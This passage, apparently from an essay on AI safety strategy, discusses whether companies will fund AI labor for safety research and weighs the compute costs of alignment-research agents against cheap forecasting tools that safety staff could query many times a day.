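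They might well fail, because the company would be giving up work that helps it compete. Carlsmith's plan for using AI labor on safety depends on companies and governments investing enough in it, and he does not assume they will. Forethought recommends winning the support of AI companies, major donors and governments before AI can do most of the research, while there is still time to influence how they use it.

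A company that agreed would still have to divide the labor between alignment research and reasoning tools. Agents that search for better training methods can use almost any amount of computing power, because there is always another method to try. Reasoning tools also need a lot of computing power while AI systems are improving them, but some cost very little to use. If each forecast costs a few dollars, a company could ask 1,000 questions a day about its own models for roughly what one of its heaviest AI users costs. A forecaster could use a very small share of the computing budget and still answer every question the company's safety staff have time to ask.
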